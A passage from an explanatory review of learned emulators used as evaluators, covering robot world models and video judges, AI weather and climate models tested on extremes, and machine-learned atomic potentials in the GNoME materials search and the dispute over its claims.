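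The scale may also explain why the ranking is so good even though the video often shows contact incorrectly. Jeon and colleagues report that objects in the video tend to fall apart or change shape once the robot touches them. A policy that reliably reaches the right object still scores at least 3 points, and it is probably better than one that reaches for the wrong object. The score can therefore rank policies well without showing whether a particular grasp would have held. That is enough for choosing a policy, but verifying a single plan requires predicting the grasp correctly.

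GPT-4o also scored too high, averaging about one point above people on the roughly 100 attempts that both scored. It sometimes gave 4 or 5 points to videos in which almost nothing had changed, and described the task as complete. The ranking was still fairly stable when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, with a Pearson correlation of 0.944. But a judge that gives such videos high scores is unsuitable for deciding whether a policy is ready to use, and a policy trained on its scores might learn to do nothing.

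Ma and colleagues reduced such errors by training a judge for the purpose. Their benchmark, WMBench, pairs real and generated attempts at eight tasks, such as folding paper boxes. It also includes 324,000 generated video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments each. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3. Scores of 2 and 3 mean that the generated attempt had the same outcome as the real one, and scores of 1 and 3 mean that the video was of good quality.

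After training on such scores, a vision-language model matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one point on 99.2%. A one-point error can still be serious, because a 1 means the outcome was wrong and a 2 means it was right. An untrained judge did much worse on a related question, how physically realistic the contact between robot and object was. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores.

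WMBench also shows that automatic measures of video quality can mislead. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, partly because a model can keep the background perfectly stable by generating a still picture regardless of the robot's actions. Measures of whether objects kept their identity and whether the perspective was right had much higher correlations, at 0.88 and 0.86. Some of that agreement arises because the human scores themselves reward good video.

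### What makes a video model a better evaluator

Ma and colleagues used the benchmark to compare design choices and found that the way the model receives the robot's actions made a large difference. When they supplied the actions as a list of numbers that the network could use, the generated arm followed the correct path hardly better than with no actions at all, scoring 0.162 compared with 0.158 on a scale where 1 is best. The score rose to 0.353 when they drew the planned gripper positions as an image, lined it up with the camera picture and fed the two in together.

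The researchers also gave one model a memory, consisting of permanent access to the first frame and a compressed record of earlier ones. Over 40 seconds, its video matched a real recording much more closely than it did without the memory, but the average squared error per pixel still grew by about three-quarters between the first 8 seconds and the last 8. In Stable Video Diffusion, the worst model they tested, the error grew about fivefold.

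Their own model, GigaWorld-1, combines these choices. They report that it beats a strong general-purpose model by 14.9%, but that figure averages six measures of the generated video, including how attractive it looks. A more relevant test compared predicted and real success rates on four tasks. Several models from the competition overestimated success, apparently because they showed plausible outcomes even for poor actions, while GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates. Ma and colleagues say that models showing success when contact would fail is still a problem to solve.

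### Whether the failures match

To improve a policy, a laboratory needs to know why the policy fails, as with the robot that reached for the banana. A world model can predict the right success rate and still show the wrong failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this problem. Their main experiments used RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator of two-armed robots, as the reference environment. They ran five policies in RoboTwin 50 times each on 20 tasks, then ran them from the same starting scenes inside each world model.

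They calculated the correlation between real and predicted success separately for each task, across the five policies, and averaged the results. They did the same for how often each policy failed at each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing. To see how much of the disagreement was chance, they also ran everything in RoboTwin a second time and compared the two runs:

| Evaluator | Correlation for success | Correlation for stage of failure |
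|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

Even the best model was far less reliable than a second run of the simulator, and several were no better than guessing. None could predict the stage at which different policies tend to fail. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, those rates were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who trusted them would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

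The models also mispredicted how often each kind of failure occurred. Zhang and colleagues separated planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from failures to carry out a sensible plan, such as dropping the right one. The predicted frequencies were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 6 points between two runs of RoboTwin. This weakens the case for diagnosing a policy by watching generated videos, although the diagnosis may have been right in the brush and banana example.

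### Small changes that make a policy fail

Zhang and colleagues also looked for places where a small change to the scene makes a policy much less reliable. In RoboTwin, they moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and picked 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Then they measured the success rates again with new random conditions, to make sure the differences weren't due to chance, and had each world model predict them.

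In one pair, the robot had to adjust a bottle. The policy succeeded every time with the bottle at an angle of −60° and never at −80°. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a decline of only 20 percentage points.

Across all seven models and 60 pairs, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change. This is partly because the selected pairs all involve large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But the models also often got the direction wrong. The best model for each kind of change correctly identified the less reliable setting in 69% of pairs when the object moved, 59% when it turned and 76% when its size changed. A second run of RoboTwin was right in at least 95% of pairs.

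A model's accuracy on one kind of change is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Ctrl-World was the best of the seven at predicting the effect of size, but it was right about rotation in only 36% of pairs. These percentages count a prediction of no change as wrong, so a model that guesses can score below 50%.

A model that underestimates such changes makes policies look more robust than they are. It might correctly predict that a policy succeeds in 80% of scenes, but not that nearly all the failures occur when the bottle stands at a certain angle. An optimiser could then choose plans that succeed in the model but fail in reality, because the model predicts similar results at that angle and others.

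### Why the correlations differ so much

Jeon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 after averaging each policy's scores over many tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task and found at most 0.597. The two results are not directly comparable, because averaging cancels errors that go in different directions on different tasks.

Averaging over tasks before computing the correlation between predicted and real success rates can raise it substantially. Suppose the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the policies differ by the same amounts on every task. Suppose also that the model's prediction for each policy and task has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation within one task will be about 10/√(10² + 20²), or 0.45. Averaging over 20 tasks first reduces the standard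 deviation of the error to 4.5 points and raises the correlation to 0.91. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different correlations if only one of them averages over tasks.

The choice of policies matters too. If their success rates had a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 10, this imaginary model would reach 0.83 even within a single task. Three of the five policies in RoboTwin were versions of π0.5 trained on 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, which may be harder to tell apart than a good policy and a bad one. But their similarity can't be the whole explanation, because a second run of RoboTwin separated the five policies very well, and the eight policies that Veo ranked correctly were also all related to each other.

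Video models learn mostly from real footage, while RoboTwin uses computer-generated images and its own approximations of friction and contact. If a video model and RoboTwin disagree about the bottle, RoboTwin could be wrong about how real bottles behave. To score policies in RoboTwin well, a video model still has to predict what happens there, but failing to do so doesn't show that it would do equally badly with a real robot.

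Finally, the studies prepared their models differently. Google DeepMind trained its version of Veo on robot recordings similar to the ordinary test scenes. Jeon and colleagues trained theirs on DROID, a large set of recordings from the same robot set-up as RoboArena. Zhang and colleagues adapted seven existing systems to each robot. In RoboTwin, their policies and models used a single camera view rather than three or four. They note that their results describe complete systems, including the adaptations, so some errors may not come from the world models themselves.

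Which result is more relevant depends on the purpose. A laboratory that wants the best general policy can average over many tasks and may get a reliable answer, but someone who wants to know whether a robot can do one particular job needs good predictions within that task, for which the evidence is much less favourable.

### Good rankings with inflated scores

A high correlation also leaves open whether the predicted success rates are right, because r stays the same if one adds a constant to every prediction or multiplies them all by a positive number. *DreamTrue* provides an example of inflated scores. The straight line that best fits the results of its baseline model is

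y = 0.919x + 0.087,

where x is the real success rate and y is the predicted one. Any policies on this line are in the right order. But a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears at 91%. The over-optimism is therefore worst for the weakest policies.

One simple explanation is that the model shows nearly every real success as a success, but also about 9% of failures. These false successes are a minor fault when ranking policies, but a much more serious one when an agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. If one plan in a hundred is good, only about 10% of the accepted plans would work.

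The bias varies between systems, so engineers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score. The version of Veo underestimated success, while *DreamTrue*'s baseline and several models in the WMBench competition overestimated it. Changing the judge can also shift the scores. Engineers have to measure the bias for the particular combination of model, judge, policy and task they use.

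### Correcting the scores with a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a small number of real ones. The real trials start from scenes that the simulator has also run, so each pair shows whether the simulator was right. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

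Suppose a policy succeeds in 62% of 1,000 simulated attempts. Engineers then run 50 randomly chosen scenes both in simulation and in reality, and the policy succeeds in 60% of the simulated runs and 48% of the real ones. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 50% for the real success rate.

The correction removes the bias on average, however large it is, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the scenes that matter. How much real testing it saves depends on how often the simulated and real results agree in individual scenes. If they differ in 8 of the 50 pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 5.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the 50 real trials alone. Matching that precision without a simulator would take about 79 real trials. If they differ in 20 of the 50 pairs, the standard error is about 9 points, which is worse than using the 50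 real trials alone.

A refined version avoids this by giving the simulated results less weight when they are less informative. With unlimited simulated trials and the best weight, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in individual scenes. A ρ of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials, and a ρ of 0.9 saves about four-fifths. The correlation of 0.989 in *RoboWorld* can't be used to estimate this saving, because it is calculated from averages over many attempts. Real and simulated results can have nearly the same average for every policy and still differ in most individual scenes.

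The remedy corrects a policy's average score, not the verdict on a particular plan. Engineers also need new pairs for each new policy, because a simulator that overestimates one policy's score by 12 points may overestimate the next one's by 30, especially if the new policy learned inside the same simulator. For some scenes, engineers can't collect pairs. For example, a laboratory can't run 50 random trials of a robot near a real human hand, though it can test the robot near a rubber one.

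## Learned weather models

Weather is a favourable case for a learned emulator. Forecasters can compare each day's forecast with what happened, without running the real trials that robot laboratories need to correct a simulated score. Records cover the whole globe for decades, and the physics is well enough known that good hand-built simulators exist for comparison. Natural weather also isn't selected to expose a model's weak spots, although researchers can search for them. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), for example, optimised a model's starting conditions to turn an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one.

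### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

A conventional forecast comes from a program that solves the equations of air motion in short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network f, which takes the state of the atmosphere x and predicts the state six or twelve hours later:

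x(t + Δt) = f(x(t)).

In a learned weather model, the state consists of quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind at about a million points on the globe and at several heights. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps is a rollout of 40 predictions, far fewer than the 600 needed for a minute of shirt folding.

Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Sampling it every six hours from 1979 to 2017 gives about 57,000 atmospheric states. Training takes a lot of compute, but a trained model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional one.

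Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was one of the first learned models to beat ECMWF's best single forecast on most standard measures. It produces one forecast for each starting state. GenCast, which followed in 2024, produces many forecasts from the same state. Like the video models, it turns random noise into a prediction, and each twelve-hour step takes 39 passes through the network.

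ECMWF put a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, that July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS is more accurate than the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower several days ahead. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that AIFS's wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, which gives roughly an extra day of warning.

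### Blurred forecasts and ensembles

Early learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns and 10 to the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. Forecasting 25 for both towns gives an average squared error of 225. Forecasting 40 for one and 10 for the other gives 450, because half the time both forecasts are wrong by 30. A model that minimises squared error will therefore forecast 25 for both. If warnings are issued for forecasts of 30 or more, neither town will get one, although one of them is certain to be hit.

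The further ahead a model forecasts, the more the possible outcomes differ, so their average becomes smoother. A smooth forecast can have a low error and still show weather that could never occur.

An ensemble avoids this by making many forecasts, called members, which can each show a sharp storm in a different place. To train a network to produce a good ensemble, researchers can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two randomly chosen members and y is the outcome, then

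CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E means the average and lower scores are better. The first term penalises members for being far from the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 40 scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 for each town. An ensemble with every member at 25 scores 15. The honest ensemble wins, so training on this score no longer favours blurring.

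AIFS ENS is trained to minimize a version of the CRPS, and its members start from the same set of slightly varied initial states as the IFS ensemble, as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains. WeatherNext 2, Google's successor to GenCast, also uses the CRPS. It combines four separately trained networks and adds random variation inside each one.

These ensembles forecast well on average. ECMWF reports that AIFS ENS improves on the IFS ensemble by up to 25%, though it does worse high in the atmosphere. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of near-surface temperature over land worldwide in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble's CRPS by 25%, and the operational version of GenCast beat it by 17%.

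But a simple statistical correction that used the IFS ensemble's past errors to adjust its average and spread improved the ensemble's score by 14%. This correction achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage over the raw forecasts without a learned weather model. ECMWF has also changed the IFS ensemble since 2022, so the gap may be different now.

An ensemble's spread should match its typical error, because users rely on the spread to judge how far to trust the forecast. In the same test, the spread of the IFS ensemble was about 65 to 70% of its error at short range, so it understated the uncertainty. For a range of variables, the spread of AIFS ENS is too large. ECMWF lists this as a known issue and is looking into rescaling the differences between the members' starting states.

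### Tiny disturbances grow too slowly

In the real atmosphere, an error too small to see on a weather map can grow within days into an error in the position of a storm. Small errors grow faster than large ones, so better measurements of today's weather bring smaller and smaller gains. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made extremely small changes to the starting state of a learned model to test whether it reproduces this effect. The resulting differences grew much too slowly. In a 2026 follow-up, they found the same fault in models of several designs, including GenCast.

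A model whose errors doubled every two days, whatever their size, would make the weather look more predictable than it is. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would add about 20 days of useful forecasts in that model, but far fewer in the real atmosphere.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect in learned weather models to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 identically designed networks on different portions of data from Lorenz 96, a standard toy model in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on all the data showed rapid error growth like the true system's, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about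 seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps, shows a similar trade-off. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The 1-hour version came much closer to realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Compounding error could explain some of this loss, because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many predictions per day. Results from the toy system suggest that the missing processes matter too, because errors still grew slowly in networks that weren't given the fast variables, even at the shortest time step.

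A learned weather model can forecast better by leaving out part of the physics. Its network learns the average effect of small eddies and clouds on large weather systems without predicting each one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and their reconstructions of past weather were useful for 6.5 days. A physics-based simulation run backwards breaks down quickly because friction and mixing can't be undone.

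The missing butterfly effect matters less for everyday forecasts because real measurements contain fairly large errors, which grow at similar rates in learned and physics-based models. Newer designs have only partly fixed the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread correctly to larger scales, but the smallest errors still grew too slowly at first.

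### Rollouts that last for decades

Weather forecasts usually stop after about two weeks. Climate emulators such as ACE2 and NeuralGCM use the same kind of loop to simulate years or decades. A decade in six-hour steps takes about 14,600 predictions, and both models have completed runs of that length. NeuralGCM has an advantage in long runs because its learned parts sit inside a physics-based model.

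A model can remain stable on this scale while its errors grow. After a few weeks, its simulated weather on a given day has no particular connection to the real weather on that day, so researchers check whether it gets the statistics right, such as average rainfall or the number of storms in a season. A climate emulator can therefore be useful for estimating how often something happens even if it can't be used to check what a particular action would lead to. A video model that generated plausible shirt folding for an hour would have the same limitation.

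Long runs can also be stable for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had to add random noise to their model's inputs during training to keep all its forecasts stable, much as Dreamer 4's developers did with video frames (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). This teaches a model to return to familiar conditions after a disturbance, which may be wrong when the real atmosphere is moving into unfamiliar ones. That would be a problem for climate emulators, because one of their main uses is to provide reliable statistics on the rarest events.

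### Cyclones the model had never seen

Sun and colleagues tested how a learned weather model handles unfamiliar conditions by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early model that takes relatively little compute to train. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they left out every moment when the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the usual scale. A control set of the same size kept the strong storms.

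Researchers trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each copy made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting states.

Hurricane Lee (2023) was one of the 20 storms. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control models reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. All the forecasts from the model trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, then recovering slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Results for the other storms were similar. Even when Sun and colleagues started the forecast after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, this model predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was breaking down.

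If officials used such a forecast to check a plan not to evacuate, they would accept a plan that fails. They could not have detected the problem from standard scores, because the model was as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points on a global grid, so doubling the average error inside them would raise the global average error by about 0.5%.

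The model could learn about strong storms in one region from those in another. When Sun and colleagues removed only the western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the model still predicted that unseen storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which all the training sets included, did not help, probably because a different physical process drives them. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 is consistent with learning across regions, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether the model learned from similar events elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data contain similar enough events from other regions, but it is hard to know in advance whether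 they do.

Newer models forecast real cyclones better, though these tests did not remove strong storms from the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones. In the 2025 season, WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions better for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. GenCast did too, and in an earlier set of storms it scored better around cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but underestimated peak winds by more. The study included only storms that happened, so it doesn't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

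Learned weather models can have trouble with storms that take rare paths, as well as with storms of rare strength. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

Part of the weakness comes from the training data, ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones therefore also learns from a database of past cyclones. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it predicts tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models, and predicts strength better than a specialised regional model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used it since 2025. This is good evidence that a learned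 model can predict strong storms when its data describe them well. It doesn't show whether the model can predict a storm stronger than any on record, because the database has no examples of one.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It covers every case in 2020 where heat, cold or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event.

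Most of the learned models beat HRES over all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records, and the more an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

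The learned models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, perhaps because they share training data, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The same is true of robot world models trained on the same recordings.

Wessel and colleagues, who are academics rather than developers of these models, replied that the comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang's study were trained to minimize squared or absolute error, so they predict something close to an average, which nearly always falls short of an extreme. HRES is a single simulation, so it can show a full-strength heatwave. The average of the physics-based IFS ensemble has the same disadvantage as the learned models. HRES predicted a higher temperature than that average in over 80% of the record cases.

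They compared ensembles with ensembles instead, using heat records from 2022. To score the forecast chance of a record, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if not). The table gives the improvement in that score three days ahead, and the share of records hotter than every member of the ensemble at forecast lengths from 12 hours to five days:

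| Ensemble | Improvement over the IFS | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave it a reasonable probability.

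The reply shows that learned ensembles can beat a physics-based one on record-breaking events, so the earlier result doesn't apply to all learned models. But it covers only one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it doesn't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Blurring can't explain the cyclone experiment, because the models trained with and without strong storms had the same design and training objective and differed only in their data. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment with WeatherNext 2, so it is unclear whether a modern ensemble would do better on a storm unlike any in its training data.

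The results also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational data contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The learned ensembles scored clearly better when judged against the operational data, which had also been used to fine-tune them. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for night-time records.

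Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent test. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record temperatures by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days, where most forecasts were for daytime. Both learned ensembles missed about half of the station records entirely, while the IFS missed 62 to 63%. Some misses are unavoidable because a grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres and a station measures the temperature at one point.

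### The physics in the training data

ECMWF produces ERA5 by running a version of the IFS and adjusting it towards the available observations, which fills the gaps left by weather stations, balloons and satellites. Each state in the training data is therefore partly the output of a hand-built simulator. AIFS ENS version 2, for example, trains first on ERA5 from 1979 to 2022 and then on ECMWF's operational data from 2018 to 2024, according to ECMWF.

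The dependence continues after training, because each new AIFS forecast starts from the IFS's estimate of the current weather. A major IFS upgrade that ECMWF prepared in 2026 changed these estimates, which made forecasts from the existing AIFS less accurate, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that training on data from the new version recovered much of the lost accuracy.

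Learned weather models are good evidence that an emulator can be faster and more accurate than the simulator it learned from, but much weaker evidence that learning can provide verifiers in fields that have no simulator. Shirt folding and negotiation, for example, have no equivalent of ERA5, the physics-based reconstruction of past weather. Some newer weather models forecast directly from observations, and their results will show how much of the success depends on that reconstruction.

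## Learned models of atomic forces in the search for new materials

Researchers looking for new materials use learned models to score millions of possible crystals and pursue only those with the best scores, whereas a weather model has to forecast whatever weather occurs. Like policy training in a world model, this kind of search tends to select the model's errors along with the good candidates.

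### Density functional theory and its emulators

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and its energy largely determines whether it can exist. The standard way to calculate that energy is density functional theory (DFT), which works out the distribution of electrons around the atomic nuclei. DFT also gives the force on each atom. A program can find the arrangement the atoms would settle into if it moves them slightly in the direction of the forces and repeats the calculation.

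The computing time needed for density functional theory (DFT) rises steeply with the number of electrons. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit of routine DFT simulations at hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) reports that DFT takes up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British supercomputer, and over 70% of the materials-science allocation at NERSC, an American computing centre.

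A learned interatomic potential is an emulator of DFT. It is a neural network that looks at each atom's neighbours, estimates that atom's contribution E_i to the energy, and adds up the contributions. The force on an atom at position r_i is the downhill slope of the total:

E = Σ E_i, f_i = −∂E/∂r_i.

Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match those from DFT on a large set of examples. The trained network is less accurate than DFT but runs orders of magnitude faster. Each early potential covered one material, whereas "universal" ones cover most of the periodic table.

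DFT is itself an approximation that replaces the hardest part of the quantum mechanics, the interaction among electrons, with a formula called a functional. Most large databases use a functional called PBE, which is faster but less accurate than the newer r²SCAN. The calculations also usually treat the crystal as if it were at absolute zero. A predicted material can therefore fail because the emulator's results differ from DFT's, which can be checked with more computation, or because DFT's results differ from experiment, which takes laboratory work to discover.

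### The test for stability

In these searches, a compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose compound AB has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and an equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂ has −1.03. AB then tends to decompose into the mixture. The lowest energies at each composition form the "convex hull", and AB lies 0.03 eV, or 30 meV, per atom above it. A candidate passes the stability test if it lies on or below the hull.

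The energy margin that decides whether a material is stable is small compared with the energies involved, so a model can predict energies well and still misclassify many materials. The classification also depends on which competing compounds are known, so a material classified as stable can be reclassified as unstable if someone later discovers a compound with a lower energy.

### How a search selects errors

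Suppose a search covers 1,000 candidates, of which 10 lie 20 meV below the hull and 990 lie 40 meV above it. The emulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 meV. Its average absolute error is therefore 16 meV, about the same as that of the best current models.

The emulator accepts a stable candidate unless it overestimates the energy by more than 20 meV, so it accepts about 8 of the 10. It accepts an unstable one only if it underestimates the energy by at least 40 meV. That happens 2.3% of the time, which produces about 23 false positives among the 990 unstable candidates. So only 27% of the accepted candidates are stable. The emulator has no bias over the whole set, but it underestimates the energies of the accepted candidates by 36 meV on average. Adding 9,000 unstable candidates would reduce the stable share to less than 4%.

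Selection does less damage when the real differences between candidates are larger than the model's errors. Riebesell and colleagues tested 13 models on about 215,000 hypothetical crystals, 15% of which are stable according to DFT. Of the 10,000 crystals that the best model ranked as most stable, about 97% really were stable. The false positives were concentrated near the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

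All the models in that test also overestimated the number of stable crystals, one by 133%, and they were more likely to pass an unstable crystal than to reject a stable one. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, which contain an unusually high share of stable materials. This fits an earlier finding by Pandey, Qu and colleagues (2021) in *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals* that a network needs a balance of low-energy and high-energy structures to predict energies accurately.

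### GNoME

The best-known search of this kind is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Merchant and colleagues generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. They predicted the candidates' energies with an ensemble of networks, then checked the most promising candidates with DFT. They added the DFT results to the training data for the next round and used newly found crystals as starting points for further swaps.

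Over six rounds, the share of the networks' picks that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%. For a version given only the chemical formula, it rose from under 3% to 33%. The final networks predicted energies with an average error of 11 meV per atom on crystals whose atoms had settled.

The repeated rounds correct the errors that the search selects, much as Amigo and colleagues' real trials corrected their robot's world model, but DFT requires little enough computation to run on a vast number of crystals. Better networks may not explain the whole rise in the hit rate, because the candidates also changed from round to round.

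GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. Many of them compete with each other, so only 381,000 (17%) remained on the convex hull after Merchant and colleagues added them all.

They also checked whether the search had exploited weaknesses in PBE, the functional that takes less computation. Under r²SCAN, 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements remained stable, compared with about 90% of those already in the Materials Project, the public database on which GNoME was built. The small difference suggests that the search exploited PBE only a little, though r²SCAN can't reveal exploitation of weaknesses that the two functionals share, such as the assumption of absolute zero.

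Other researchers had independently made crystals that matched 736 of the structures. This shows that some of the predictions are right, but it doesn't give a success rate because nobody counted the failed attempts.

### The dispute over novelty and usefulness

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined part of the GNoME database as experimental chemists. They called the work an exciting advance but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

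Cheetham and Seshadri object mainly to how the GNoME database arranges atoms. One of its compounds contains terbium and samarium, two metals whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. The database places them at separate, regular positions, but in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, because entropy favours disorder at the temperatures where chemists make such materials. The disordered version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. Cheetham and Seshadri found so many similar cases that the database's overall statistics look wrong. Its four most common types of crystal symmetry, which cover about 34% of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of them.

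A more accurate emulator would not fix this, because the error is in the DFT calculation it copies. Another entry, TbSmF₃₀, contains far more fluorine than the rules of valence allow, including fluorine molecules trapped in the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest that such entries may come from DFT's difficulty with elements that are normally gases. If so, the search exploited an error in a hand-built method, much as a policy exploits errors in a learned model.

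To assess usefulness, they counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that do not occur in usable quantities in nature. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the database.

To check novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. With a sample this small, the true share of entries with known structures could still be as low as about 70%. By their own definition, a known structure with a new composition can also count as a new compound, so the test shows that the entries are less original than they look, but not that they are all duplicates.

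A DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stands by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. The two sides are partly addressing different claims. The evidence that GNoME's crystals are stable under DFT is good, but the paper also describes them as a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity, and DFT can't establish that.

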